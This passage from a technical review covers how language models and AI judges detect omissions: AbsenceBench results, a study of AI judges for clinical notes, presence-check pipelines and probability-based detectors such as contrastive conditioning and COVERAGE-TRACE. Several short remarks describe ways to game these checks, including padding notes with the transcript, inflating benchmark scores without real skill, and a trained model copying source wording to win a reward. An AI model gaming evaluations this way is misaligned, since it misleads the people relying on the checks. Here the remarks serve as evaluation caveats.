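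Later work has sometimes treated the stronger version as settled. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI judges for clinical notes, says that the placeholder experiment confirmed the mechanism. It also points out that a judge can't use placeholders as a remedy, because inserting one requires already knowing where the omission is.

### Is the test still hard?

A slightly newer model nearly solved two of the three tasks, which is the best evidence against a fundamental limitation. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks so that software agents can rerun them, and AbsenceBench was one of its test cases. The rerun covered 3,278 pairs and used Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, with two prompts.

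| Model and prompt | Poems | Numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original prompt | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompt | 98.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, generic prompt | 98.6 | 100.0 | 23.4 |

Claude 4 Sonnet scored low on code because it listed too many lines. With the original prompt, it found 99.9% of the deleted lines, but its precision was only 28.8%. An average code change had 3.8 missing lines, and the model listed 13.1. With the generic prompt, which didn't tell it to ignore the unchanged lines around each edit, it listed 26.1. Someone using the model to detect omissions would find nearly all of them in its list, but most of the list would be false alarms. Fu and colleagues published only F1 for each kind of material, so it is unclear whether the earlier models failed on code in the same way.

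The way the test is run also affects scores substantially. In a first attempt, Claude 4 Sonnet stopped following the instructions on long inputs, and its F1 over all pairs was 71.3 with the original prompt. In a rerun with smaller batches and checks for skipped and misplaced answers, its F1 was 96.1. Some of the improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore come from more careful testing.

*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with AbsenceBench, tested newer models on contracts, code changes and sets of maths problems. GPT-5.2 did best in most settings. Reasoning consistently raised its scores on contracts but mostly failed to help Gemini 3.0 Flash. The main finding is that models became worse at finding deleted lines in contracts and maths problems when the researchers inserted stray spaces into words, as faulty scans do. Scores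 were lowest at moderate levels of damage and partly recovered when a space separated every letter. The damage had less effect on finding inserted lines. The models therefore seem to rely on closely matching the wording of the two documents.

So the poem and number-sequence parts of the test are no longer hard. The 44.7 on code is a 2025 model's score, and current models probably do better. The official AbsenceBench leaderboard, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, doesn't show whether they do, because in June 2026 it still listed only the original models, with a top score of 71.2.

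### Why a lost point is harder to find than a deleted line

Even a perfect score on AbsenceBench would be little evidence that a model can judge a summary. The benchmark counts every deleted line as missing, regardless of its content. A clinical note leaves out most of a consultation on purpose, so a model judging the note also has to decide which omissions matter, and it can't do that just by comparing the note with the transcript.

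Matching is also harder for notes than in AbsenceBench, which keeps the remaining lines word for word, so an ordinary file-comparison program can solve it. A note might shorten "I came out in hives when they gave me penicillin" to "penicillin allergy", or cover it with a vaguer phrase such as "drug reactions discussed". The judge has to decide whether the note still conveys the point.

A summary can also put its content in a different order. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) shows why order matters by counting the comparisons that a task requires. If two documents have 100 passages each in the same order, about 100 comparisons are enough to find a deletion. If the passages are shuffled, any passage in one document could match any passage in the other, so there are up to 10,000 pairs to check.

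A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained separately on each of 22 tasks, including an ordered and a shuffled version of the deletion test. As inputs grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on the 12 tasks that need only a fixed number of passes, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on the 10 that need many more comparisons. These averages include tasks unrelated to omissions, but they suggest that comparing a long record with a summary that rearranges it will be harder for a judge than comparing two aligned copies.

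AbsenceBench also tells the model that lines may be missing and asks it only to find them. A judge that grades a summary for overall quality isn't told that anything may be missing. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their format may overestimate how well models would do in more natural settings, and that solving the benchmark wouldn't show that a model handles omissions well.

A developer could also raise the score without improving a model's judgement of summaries. A model that can run code could call a file-comparison program and get every line right. Training on millions of deletions, which a program can easily generate, might also raise the score, but it would teach the model to match lines rather than to recognise which facts a reader needs.

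## Missing facts in clinical notes: testing AI judges

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Having people check every note is expensive, so vendors and hospitals turn to AI judges, which read the transcript and the note and flag problems. These judges need to catch omissions, which made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-drafted notes from 2024 and 2025.

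*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study from August 2026, tests how often this happens. Its lead author, the physician Sebastian Fox, gives an address at Composo, a company that builds AI evaluation tools. The study tests one of the company's judges and recommends a method its authors designed, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They also released the benchmark and the prompts, so others can check the work.

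In a companion study, the same team had three commercial scribes write 565 notes on 142 consultations. A panel of models confirmed at least one error in 31% of the notes and at least one omission in 15%. The panel applied a strict standard, so the true share of notes with omissions is probably higher.

### Building notes with a known omission

To test a judge, Fox and colleagues needed notes that they knew were missing a particular fact. Researchers often use clinicians' own notes as the answer key, so the team first had a model compare 98 of them with the transcripts. The notes came from two public collections of simulated consultations, PriMock57 from the UK and ACI-Bench from the US. The model found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. More than half of the discrepancies in PriMock57 were missing facts. Others were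 guesses recorded as facts, as when a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The model's audit was strict, and PriMock57's notes are brief by design, so some of the gaps may be reasonable choices. Even so, an answer key with this many gaps can't reliably show what a scribe left out.

The team therefore built the answer key from the transcripts:

1. A model lists the facts that a complete note should include, without seeing any note. Three further model calls check the list.
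2. A model corrects the clinician's note against the transcript and the list. This produces the intact note.
3. A program or a model removes, adds or alters one fact in a copy.
4. Models from two different families check the edit.

The first step worked well on 27 consultations for which people had already written lists, recovering 646 of their 650 facts.

The result is 500 pairs of notes, each with an intact note and a copy with one change. The main tests use 495 of these pairs. The copy is missing a fact in 293 of them, has an extra fact in 95, and has an altered fact in 107.

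Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes contain repetition. The intact notes stated 32% of the facts in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every mention of a fact, 55 (44%) failed the final check. In 29 of these, some trace of the fact remained, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally. Some attempts failed for both reasons, and others removed a neighbouring fact by mistake. Some targets were also hard to remove because they combined several facts, such as a patient's whole medical and surgical history. The final set has 150 complete removals, 86 in which a fragment of the fact survives, and 57 in which the note still states the fact somewhere else.

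Each removed fact also has a severity grade. A fact is critical if its omission could change treatment or create a safety risk, supporting if its omission would only weaken the record, and peripheral if its omission would have no clinical consequence. When two models graded facts without further guidance, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric that defined the grades and gave examples, kappa was 0.66. Fox and colleagues point out that the whole difference can't be attributed to the rubric, because the lower figure comes from two generations of one model family grading 171 items, while the higher one comes from models from two families grading 683 items. When they applied the rubric to the original matched items, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is still a large improvement.

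Only 39 of the 293 removed facts are peripheral, but a good note might well leave those out. The benchmark tests whether facts from the transcript appear in the note, which is a stricter standard than whether the note serves its purpose. No clinician outside the team has checked whether a note should contain the removed facts.

### Comparing two notes and flagging one

The main experiment used one GPT-family model as the judge, with reasoning switched off. The experiment's eight versions differed in three ways: whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times.

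One of the two ways Fox and colleagues measured performance was a paired test, in which the judge scores the flawed note and the intact one separately. The result is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower score, with each tie counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. For example, the best version gave the note with an omission a lower score in 43% of pairs, the same score in 41% and a higher score in 16%. That gives 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63.

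In the single-note test, the judge sees one note and decides whether to flag it. This is closer to real use, because a hospital has no intact version for comparison. The share of flawed notes that a judge flags means little without its false-alarm rate (the share of intact notes it flags), because a judge that flags every note catches every omission. The table shows four of the eight versions.

| What the judge looks for and how it answers | Paired: added or altered facts | Paired: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
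|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements only, yes or no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also omissions, yes or no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Also omissions, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Also omissions, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight versions, the paired result ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. As expected, a judge checking only for false statements was at chance on omissions. The versions that also checked for missing information are a fairer test, and they scored 0.54 to 0.63. Even for omissions of critical facts, the best version reached only 0.68.

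None of the eight judges was usable on single notes. The yes-or-no judges that looked for omissions flagged many notes, including nearly a third of the intact ones. The judges that gave scores rarely flagged anything. Changing their thresholds didn't help much, because notes with omissions and intact notes received similar scores.

The GPT-family model and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both much worse at finding omissions than added or altered facts. With Gemini as the judge, two of the versions scored 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered facts, but 0.55 and 0.68 for omissions. The better of the two still detected some omissions in single notes, flagging 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of intact ones. The finding that an ordinary judge can't detect omissions in single notes therefore applies only to the GPT-family model at these settings. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely,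 which may have helped it.

Fox and colleagues also cite Alexandra DeLucia and colleagues (2026), who tested judges on the completeness of medical chatbot answers and found that they performed at or slightly above chance. Changing the prompt mostly made the judges more or less likely to flag an answer, without making them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

Khizar Hussain and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in the responses of mental-health chatbots, where F1 scores were higher for detecting omissions than for detecting hallucinations. The different task may explain this, or the metric may, because F1 depends on how common a fault is. A judge that flags every response gets an F1 of 0.46 if 30% of responses have the fault, but 0.18 if only 10% do. Omissions could therefore have scored higher because they were more common, even if they were no easier to find.

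People may not share the AI judges' tendency to miss omissions more often than errors. In a 2025 study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions and about the same share of planted errors. The physicians were not checking notes against transcripts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Remedies that failed

The eight versions also test three simple remedies: asking the judge to check for missing information, asking for a score instead of a verdict, and judging eight times instead of once. Each remedy raised the paired result for omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average. Together they raised it from 0.50 to 0.63, but the judge was still not usable on single notes.

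Fox and colleagues also edited the prompt of the company's own judge, which contained an explicit instruction that omissions aren't errors. Deleting that instruction lowered the paired result from 0.52 to 0.51. The most useful change of wording was adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions, which raised the paired result to 0.56. The share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged rose from 13.1% to 25.6%, while the share of intact notes it flagged stayed at 12.1%.

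The next test used GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. It describes the judge's mistakes to a model, has the model rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score better. The best rewrite for an ordinary judge improved the paired result by only 0.004 on consultations GEPA hadn't used.

GEPA tested every prompt with reasoning switched off, so that failure is weak evidence about whether better prompts would help a judge that is allowed to reason. Setting reasoning to high raised one ordinary judge's score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a held-out set of 131 omissions, with no change to its prompt. No other remedy produced as large a gain, but the judge was still far better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions.

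### Turning absence into presence checks

The repair that worked best was to replace the open question "Is anything missing from this note?" with a list of presence checks, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" An omission leaves no text for the judge to point to, as with the deleted lines in AbsenceBench, but a presence check tells the judge exactly what to look for.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions. Their pipeline has four steps:

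1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest for severity. About 38 facts remain per note.
3. The judge marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. Another check reviews the facts marked absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step makes a large difference. On the held-out set, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of notes with omissions, while flagging notes below a recall threshold caught 7.6%, using the same verdicts and at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact in 38 barely changes recall, which averaged 0.953 for intact notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission.

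The other version is a single prompt that GEPA wrote in an earlier search. Its instructions are to list the facts in the transcript, look for each one in the note and give a score. The prompt hardly worked with reasoning switched off. With reasoning set to high, the judge gave nearly all intact notes a perfect 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored below 10.

| | Pipeline | Evolved prompt |
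|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quote from the transcript | A score below 10 |

The evolved prompt catches more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost, or about a third if several notes cover the same consultation and the pipeline can reuse its list of facts. However, the evolved prompt's results in the table come from a majority vote over three runs, while its price appears to be for one. Single runs flagged 39% to 41% of notes with an omission and 6% to 10% of intact notes, so one run may be enough for a user who can accept slightly more false alarms.

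The pipeline's main advantage is that its flags are easier to act on. A doctor can check a named allergy in seconds but would have to reread the whole note to check a score of 9. The pipeline also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 3 of the 112 intact notes while the evolved prompt flagged 7, but this difference is less certain because the counts are small.

The pipeline is also poor at finding false statements, since an invented fact doesn't remove any of the listed facts. Its paired result for added or altered facts was 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the evolved prompt. Anyone using the pipeline therefore needs a separate check for false statements.

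### Why presence checks help

To find out which part of the pipeline matters, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score. Its paired result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. The list therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.22 improvement, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. A judge with both the list and high reasoning reached only 0.70, so reasoning doesn't replace the separate verdicts.

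The evidence for the evolved prompt is weaker. With the same reasoning setting, an ordinary prompt that didn't ask for a list had a paired result of 0.670, practically the same as the evolved prompt's 0.669. Reasoning may therefore explain much of the evolved prompt's success. The evolved prompt is usable on single notes because it gives intact notes a perfect score, but Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the ordinary prompt would do the same.

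The pipeline also resembles the procedure that created the benchmark. Both begin by listing facts from the transcript, and the same model writes both lists, so the pipeline might do well partly because it picks out the same facts as the answer key. Fox and colleagues reply that a simple fact-checking method with different prompts and a different model for the list reached 0.80 on the same pairs. The shared model is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although that method also lists facts from the transcript.

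Fox also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had reached which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. This supports the pipeline's verdicts, but the evidence is limited because it covers only ten selected notes and Fox designed the method. Fox separately graded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule, and only one seemed critical at first. After seeing more context, Fox rated six as critical and considered all ten clinically important.

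### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both versions fail when the note states the missing fact somewhere else. Suppose the allergy section of a note doesn't mention penicillin, but the plan includes "doxycycline, as penicillin-allergic". The note passes a presence check because it does record the allergy.

The benchmark has 57 pairs like this. The pipeline flagged none of their flawed notes, and the evolved prompt flagged 4 (7.0%), close to its false-alarm rate. By contrast, the evolved prompt flagged 53% of the notes missing the fact entirely and 28% of those that kept a fragment. Without the 57 pairs, overall detection rates would be 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the evolved prompt.

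In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the surviving statement was under a different heading, where someone who looks only at the allergy section would miss it. If the next doctor reads the whole note, it is reasonable to argue that nothing was omitted, because the information is still there. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would treat the problem as a misplaced fact, but they haven't tested this.

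Because of the same weakness, a scribe could easily game the checks by ending a note with a copy of the transcript. The note would pass almost every presence check but be harder to use. Judges can also credit a vague mention as if it were the full fact, which matters when checklists are used for training.

### From test notes to real ones

Fox and colleagues also ran both methods and the best of the eight ordinary judges on 261 notes written by the commercial scribes. The panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174. Each method used the same threshold as on the benchmark.

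| Method | Benchmark: notes with an omission flagged | Benchmark: false alarms | Real notes: notes with an omission flagged | Real notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All three methods flagged far more of the notes with omissions on real notes than on the benchmark, but false alarms also rose, especially for the pipeline and the evolved prompt. A benchmark note lacks one fact, while real notes tend to lack several. The pipeline flagged an average of 2.0 facts as missing per real note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note. Some of the false alarms may therefore be omissions that the panel missed, so the false-alarm rates are upper limits.

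A threshold that works on the benchmark can't be used unchanged on real notes. When the team lowered the threshold to flag only scores below 8, the evolved prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the others. Both rates are better than the ordinary judge's, but the team chose the threshold using the same notes, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

The pipeline flagged 45 notes that had a confirmed omission. In 34 of them, about three in four, it named a missing fact that matched one the panel had found. This figure is approximate because a program judged the matches by comparing the wording of the facts.

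### Other ways to choose the facts

A list of presence checks is useful only if it covers the facts that matter. Fox and colleagues grade importance using a model with a rubric, while other detectors use different methods.

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, judged importance by a fact's effect on the diagnosis. GPT-4 lists the facts in a consultation, finds those missing from the summary of the patient's history, and draws up a list of up to ten possible diagnoses. It then rates each missing fact as critical, important or other, for a penalty i of 1, 0.5 or 0.1. A second penalty, u, is 1/n, where n is the number of facts that point to the same underlying process for a given diagnosis. The total for a summary is

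$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{f\,\in\,\text{missing facts}} \max(i_f, u_f)$$

where u_f is the highest such value for fact f. If fever, chills and headache all point to inflammation, leaving out one of them gives a u of 1/3. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only sign of a *Listeria* infection, leaving it out gives a u of 1, even if that diagnosis is unlikely. This protects the kind of fact that a general rating of importance tends to miss.

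In one example, a summary for a woman with fatigue leaves out her low haemoglobin, which gets a penalty of 1, and her trip to Vermont, which gets 0.1. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could become critical if her doctor suspected Lyme disease.

Three doctors checked GPT-4's decisions on 330 facts. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89% of the time on its importance. These figures don't correct for chance agreement, and the doctors saw some of GPT-4's answers already filled in, which may have influenced their own. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about which answers they saw. For summaries written by GPT-4, the penalty barely correlated with ROUGE, which suggests that word overlap is a poor substitute for checking for omissions.

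As Lin and colleagues describe it, EmbedKDECheck (2025) converts the source and the summary into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then uses a statistical method called kernel density estimation to find parts of the source that have little in the summary close to them. This takes little compute, but the method doesn't judge importance, so small talk that the summary rightly leaves out could look the same as a missing allergy.

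CARE (2026) has language models rate every sentence in the source for clinical importance and for how well the summary covers it. It sets thresholds for both ratings with conformal risk control, a method that uses labelled examples to keep an expected error rate below a chosen limit. CARE requires a lot of computation, because a hospital record can contain hundreds of sentences and the models have to rate each one for every summary.

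OmitEHR, the detector from the first section, avoids most of that cost. A small model trained on clinicians' past summaries ranks the sentences, so a language model checks only the top 100. Screening takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model rate every sentence.

Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with a pipeline that used a language model for the ranking too. They ran both methods on AI-written summaries of 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians then reviewed each method's top ten suggested omissions per summary, without knowing which method had produced them.

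| Suggested omissions, out of 250 | OmitEHR | Language model ranks sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |

Past summaries therefore seem to be a better guide to what clinicians consider important than a language model's ratings. But the clinicians agreed on only half of the OmitEHR suggestions that either of them confirmed. They also saw a short machine-written explanation next to each suggestion, which could have influenced them. The review included no control sentences to show how often they would confirm a false suggestion.

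The review measures the precision of the suggestions but not their recall, so it doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To find out, clinicians would have had to read whole records of about 580 sentences each. In a separate test on 750 hospital stays, a model labelled which sentences in the record were reflected in the clinician's summary. The 100 highest-ranked sentences included on average only 52% of these, partly because long records have more than 100 such sentences. OmitEHR can't report a fact as missing if it appears only in sentences ranked below the top 100.

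## Detecting an omission by editing the source

One kind of detector keeps the text fixed, removes or changes one fact in the source, and measures how much a language model's probability for the text changes. It doesn't need a judge to decide what is missing. If a note records a penicillin allergy, it should become less probable when the allergy is removed from the transcript. If the probability hardly changes, the note probably doesn't convey the allergy.

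The idea is simplest in machine translation, where almost everything in the source should survive and nobody has to decide which facts matter.

### Contrastive conditioning

Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, call their version contrastive conditioning. An ordinary translation model scores a translation Y of a source sentence X:

$$\text{score}(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|} \log p(y_i \mid X, y_{<i})$$

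The program first scores the translation by the average log-probability of its tokens, each predicted from the source and the tokens before it. A score closer to 0 means a more probable translation. The program then deletes one phrase at a time from the source and scores the same translation again. If deleting a phrase raises the score, the translation probably omits that phrase, because it fits the shortened source better than the full one.

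Their example is a German translation that leaves out "after landing". Suppose the English is "Turn on your phone after landing" and the German is "Schalten Sie Ihr Telefon ein.", which means only "Turn on your phone." The probabilities here are invented:

| Token | Full source | Without "after landing" | Without "your phone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schalten | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sie | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
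| Ihr | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Telefon | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ein | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Score** | **−0.66** | **−0.29** | **−1.19** |

Given the full source, "ein" is improbable straight after "Telefon", because "nach der Landung" should come between them. Deleting "after landing" from the source makes "ein" more probable and raises the score, so the program reports an omission. Deleting "your phone" lowers the score, so the program treats that phrase as translated.

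A grammar parser identifies which phrases to delete. Each must be a complete, unbroken unit that contains a content word, such as a noun or a number. An average English–German sentence takes about 30 scorings. The scoring model can be different from the one that produced the translation.

### Accuracy on real translations

Vamvas and Sennrich compared the flags with professional annotations of machine translations from 2020. A flag counted as correct if any annotator had marked an omission anywhere in the sentence. They also trained a separate detector on artificial omissions. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the F1 score a detector would get by flagging every sentence.

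| Languages | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Contrastive conditioning | 22.3 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| English–German | Trained detector | 40.3 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 |
| Chinese–English | Contrastive conditioning | 25.8 | 62.0 | 36.5 | 30.1 |
| Chinese–English | Trained detector | 49.6 | 9.4 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Contrastive conditioning has the higher F1, but its score is only slightly better than flagging everything would achieve. Its precision is more informative. Annotators marked omissions in 10% of the English–German sentences and 18% of the Chinese–English ones, so a flagged sentence is about twice as likely as average to contain an omission in English–German, but less than 50% more likely in Chinese–English.

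The annotations were also incomplete. When language experts checked the flagged phrases, they judged 36.3% to be real omissions in English–German and 13.8% in Chinese–English. One translation from Chinese had dropped "at present", which none of the original annotators had marked. The program also flagged words that didn't need translating, such as "few" in "the next few days", which German can express as "in den nächsten Tagen".

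Both detectors did far better on artificial omissions. For English–German, the trained detector had an F1 of 95.3 and contrastive conditioning had 88.9.

### Omissions and hallucinations in HalOmi

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested other detectors on real errors in 18 translation directions. Professional translators labelled omissions and hallucinations in 144 to 197 translations per direction, all produced by one of Meta's translation models. Such errors are rare, so the researchers chose many translations that looked suspicious.

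The scores below show how often a detector ranks the worse of two translations as worse, where 0.5 is chance. For the omission scores, Dale and colleagues excluded translations that also contained hallucinations.

| Detector | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the translation | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Similarity of source and translation (LaBSE) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.67 | 0.65 |
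| How much each source token contributed (ALTI-T) | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Most detectors did worse on omissions. Log-probability, which contrastive conditioning also uses, was barely better than chance when computed without editing the source. This is plausible because a gap may affect only one or two tokens, as with "ein" in the example, while an unusual but complete translation can have a low probability throughout. Scoring the same translation against the source with and without a phrase should cancel some of this variation between sentences. Dale and colleagues didn't test contrastive conditioning, so its score on HalOmi is unknown.

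*M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) seems to find the opposite. On HalOmi, a model's average log-probability rose steadily with the share of the source that a translation covered. But hallucinated translations also cover little of the source, so log-probability could rise with coverage overall and still be poor at finding omissions in otherwise faithful translations.

ALTI-T detected omissions best because it measures whether the translation model used each part of the source. It requires access to that model's internal calculations.

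Dale and colleagues also produced artificial errors by weakening the translation model's connection to the source. ALTI-T's score fell from 0.77 to 0.62 on these errors, and the entailment check scored highest, at 0.69. A detector's results on artificial omissions may therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects real ones.

More recently, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) compared words directly in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*. Their method finds the closest match in the translation for each source word and treats words without a good match as possible omissions. On translations from 2024, their best version ranked an omitted word above another word 87% of the time for English–German and 80% for Japanese–Chinese. These figures can't be compared directly with the F1 scores above.

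### COVERAGE-TRACE

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) applies the idea to summaries. A person chooses a fact in the source, and the program replaces it with an alternative of the same kind, leaving the rest of the source unchanged. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" becomes two thirds, one half or one third.

Let ℓ(S | X) be the average log-probability of the tokens in summary S given source X, as in the translation score, and let X⁽ᵏ⁾ be the source after the k-th replacement. With K replacements, the score is

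$$\text{omission score} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X^{(k)})\right]$$

Suppose a summary that mentions the three quarters has an average log-probability of −1.50 with the real source and −1.62, −1.58 and −1.60 with the three edited ones. The drops are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10, so the score is −0.10. If the drops for a summary that omits the figure are only 0.01, 0.00 and 0.02, its score is −0.01, and this higher score indicates an omission.

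If a translation omits a phrase, deleting that phrase from the source should make the translation more probable, so zero is a natural cut-off for the change in probability. Summaries leave out most of their source, so changing an omitted fact in the source should barely change the summary's probability. Users therefore have to choose a threshold, but Karkehabadi and colleagues report only how well the score ranks summaries, not how many false alarms a threshold would produce.

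It is also hard to choose one threshold because the score averages over the whole summary. If a replacement lowers the probability of one word from 0.5 to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the average log-probability drops by 0.092 in a 25-token summary but by only 0.009 in a 250-token one. The longer summary could therefore appear to omit a fact that it states.

### Results on 80 pairs of summaries

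The only test uses 80 pairs of summaries based on QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts with human-written summaries. Each pair contains an original summary and a version that lacks one fact. Fixed rules produced the omissions, often by replacing a detail with something vaguer, such as "nearly three quarters" with "a large share" or "titanium" with "lighter alloy". The test therefore measures lost detail at least as much as completely missing facts.

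Four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 scored the summaries. The table shows how often a summary with an omission got a higher omission score than one without, counting all combinations and not just matched pairs. Chance is again 0.5.

| Change to the source | Falcon 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replacement | 0.779 | 0.756 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| Up to three replacements, averaged | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.764 | 0.814 |
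| Fact deleted | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.731 | 0.764 |
| Unrelated text deleted | 0.493 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.527 |
| Replacement meant for another example | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| No change (log-probability alone) | 0.581 | 0.601 | 0.591 | 0.603 |
| One replacement, minus the effect of a paraphrase | 0.610 | 0.594 | 0.591 | 0.624 |

The two control edits performed close to chance, so the score responds to the particular fact. Since deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it once, it may not be necessary to search carefully for a plausible alternative.

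Most of Falcon's 0.046 gain may come from something other than averaging. Falcon scored 0.779 with the standard single replacement and averaged 0.809 when Karkehabadi and colleagues picked one of the available replacements at random. Averaging over all of them added only another 0.016. Averaging also makes the result depend less on which replacement is chosen.

The last row shows the most serious problem. Changing "simple" to "straightforward" in a source keeps the fact but can still make a summary that uses the word "simple" less probable. Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such paraphrases from the effect of changing the fact, and the scores fell almost to the level of log-probability alone. Some of the fall could be noise from the subtraction, since a program wrote the paraphrases and nobody checked them. But much of the original signal apparently comes from shared wording,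 so a summary that states a fact in different words from the source might be flagged for omitting it.

The best of the eight baselines, an entailment check, scored 0.640. Combining entailment with a yes-or-no verdict from Qwen2.5 14B on the chosen fact scored 0.622. Asking the same model eight times whether the summary omitted anything scored 0.552, but this baseline didn't specify which fact to look for. Several baselines were the team's own approximations of published methods, and none used a leading current model. The results therefore don't show that COVERAGE-TRACE is better than a good presence check.

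An automated audit later found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs. Excluding those 12 pairs hardly changed the results, although the audit marked another 16 cases for human review. COVERAGE-TRACE has not yet been tested on omissions that a summariser made on its own, which matters given the HalOmi results.

### Repeated and guessable facts

If a patient mentions an allergy twice and the program edits only one mention, the other still supports the note, so the probability hardly changes and the program wrongly reports an omission. At least one of the 12 faulty pairs had this problem.

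*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) shows how much repetition matters in a related task. The method it examines hides each part of a page in turn to find the part that most helps predict an answer, then discards ambiguous cases. The method kept 68% of questions whose answer appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose answer appeared more than once. Editing every mention would solve the problem, but finding them all is hard, as Fox and colleagues discovered when they tried to remove facts from clinical notes.

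A fact that the model can predict without the source causes the same kind of false alarm. If a summary says that a meeting took place in Paris, France, deleting "France" from the source barely lowers the summary's log-probability because the model can predict "France" from "Paris". *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses a small drop in log-probability as a sign that a model is relying on its training instead of the source. In such cases, replacing the fact should help more than deleting it, since the edited source then contradicts the summary.

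### Practical limits

The result depends on the scoring model. Falcon 7B did best in all but one of the tests that changed or removed the chosen fact without adjusting for paraphrase, and the newer Qwen2.5 7B did worst, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better detector.

The method also requires the scoring model's probability for every token in a supplied text. Open-weight models can provide these probabilities, but some commercial services don't offer them. An open-weight model can still score a summary that a closed model wrote.

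Most importantly, someone has to decide which facts to test, a step Karkehabadi and colleagues leave outside their method. The method replaces the judge, but it still needs the same list of important facts that a set of presence checks does. Testing 38 facts, the average number in Fox and colleagues' pipeline, with three replacements each would take 115 scorings per note, including one with the original source.

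### Use as a training target

No published work seems to have tested contrastive conditioning or COVERAGE-TRACE as a training reward. Because the COVERAGE-TRACE score changes with wording, a model trained on it might learn to copy the source's phrases for any fact likely to be tested, even where a paraphrase would be clearer.

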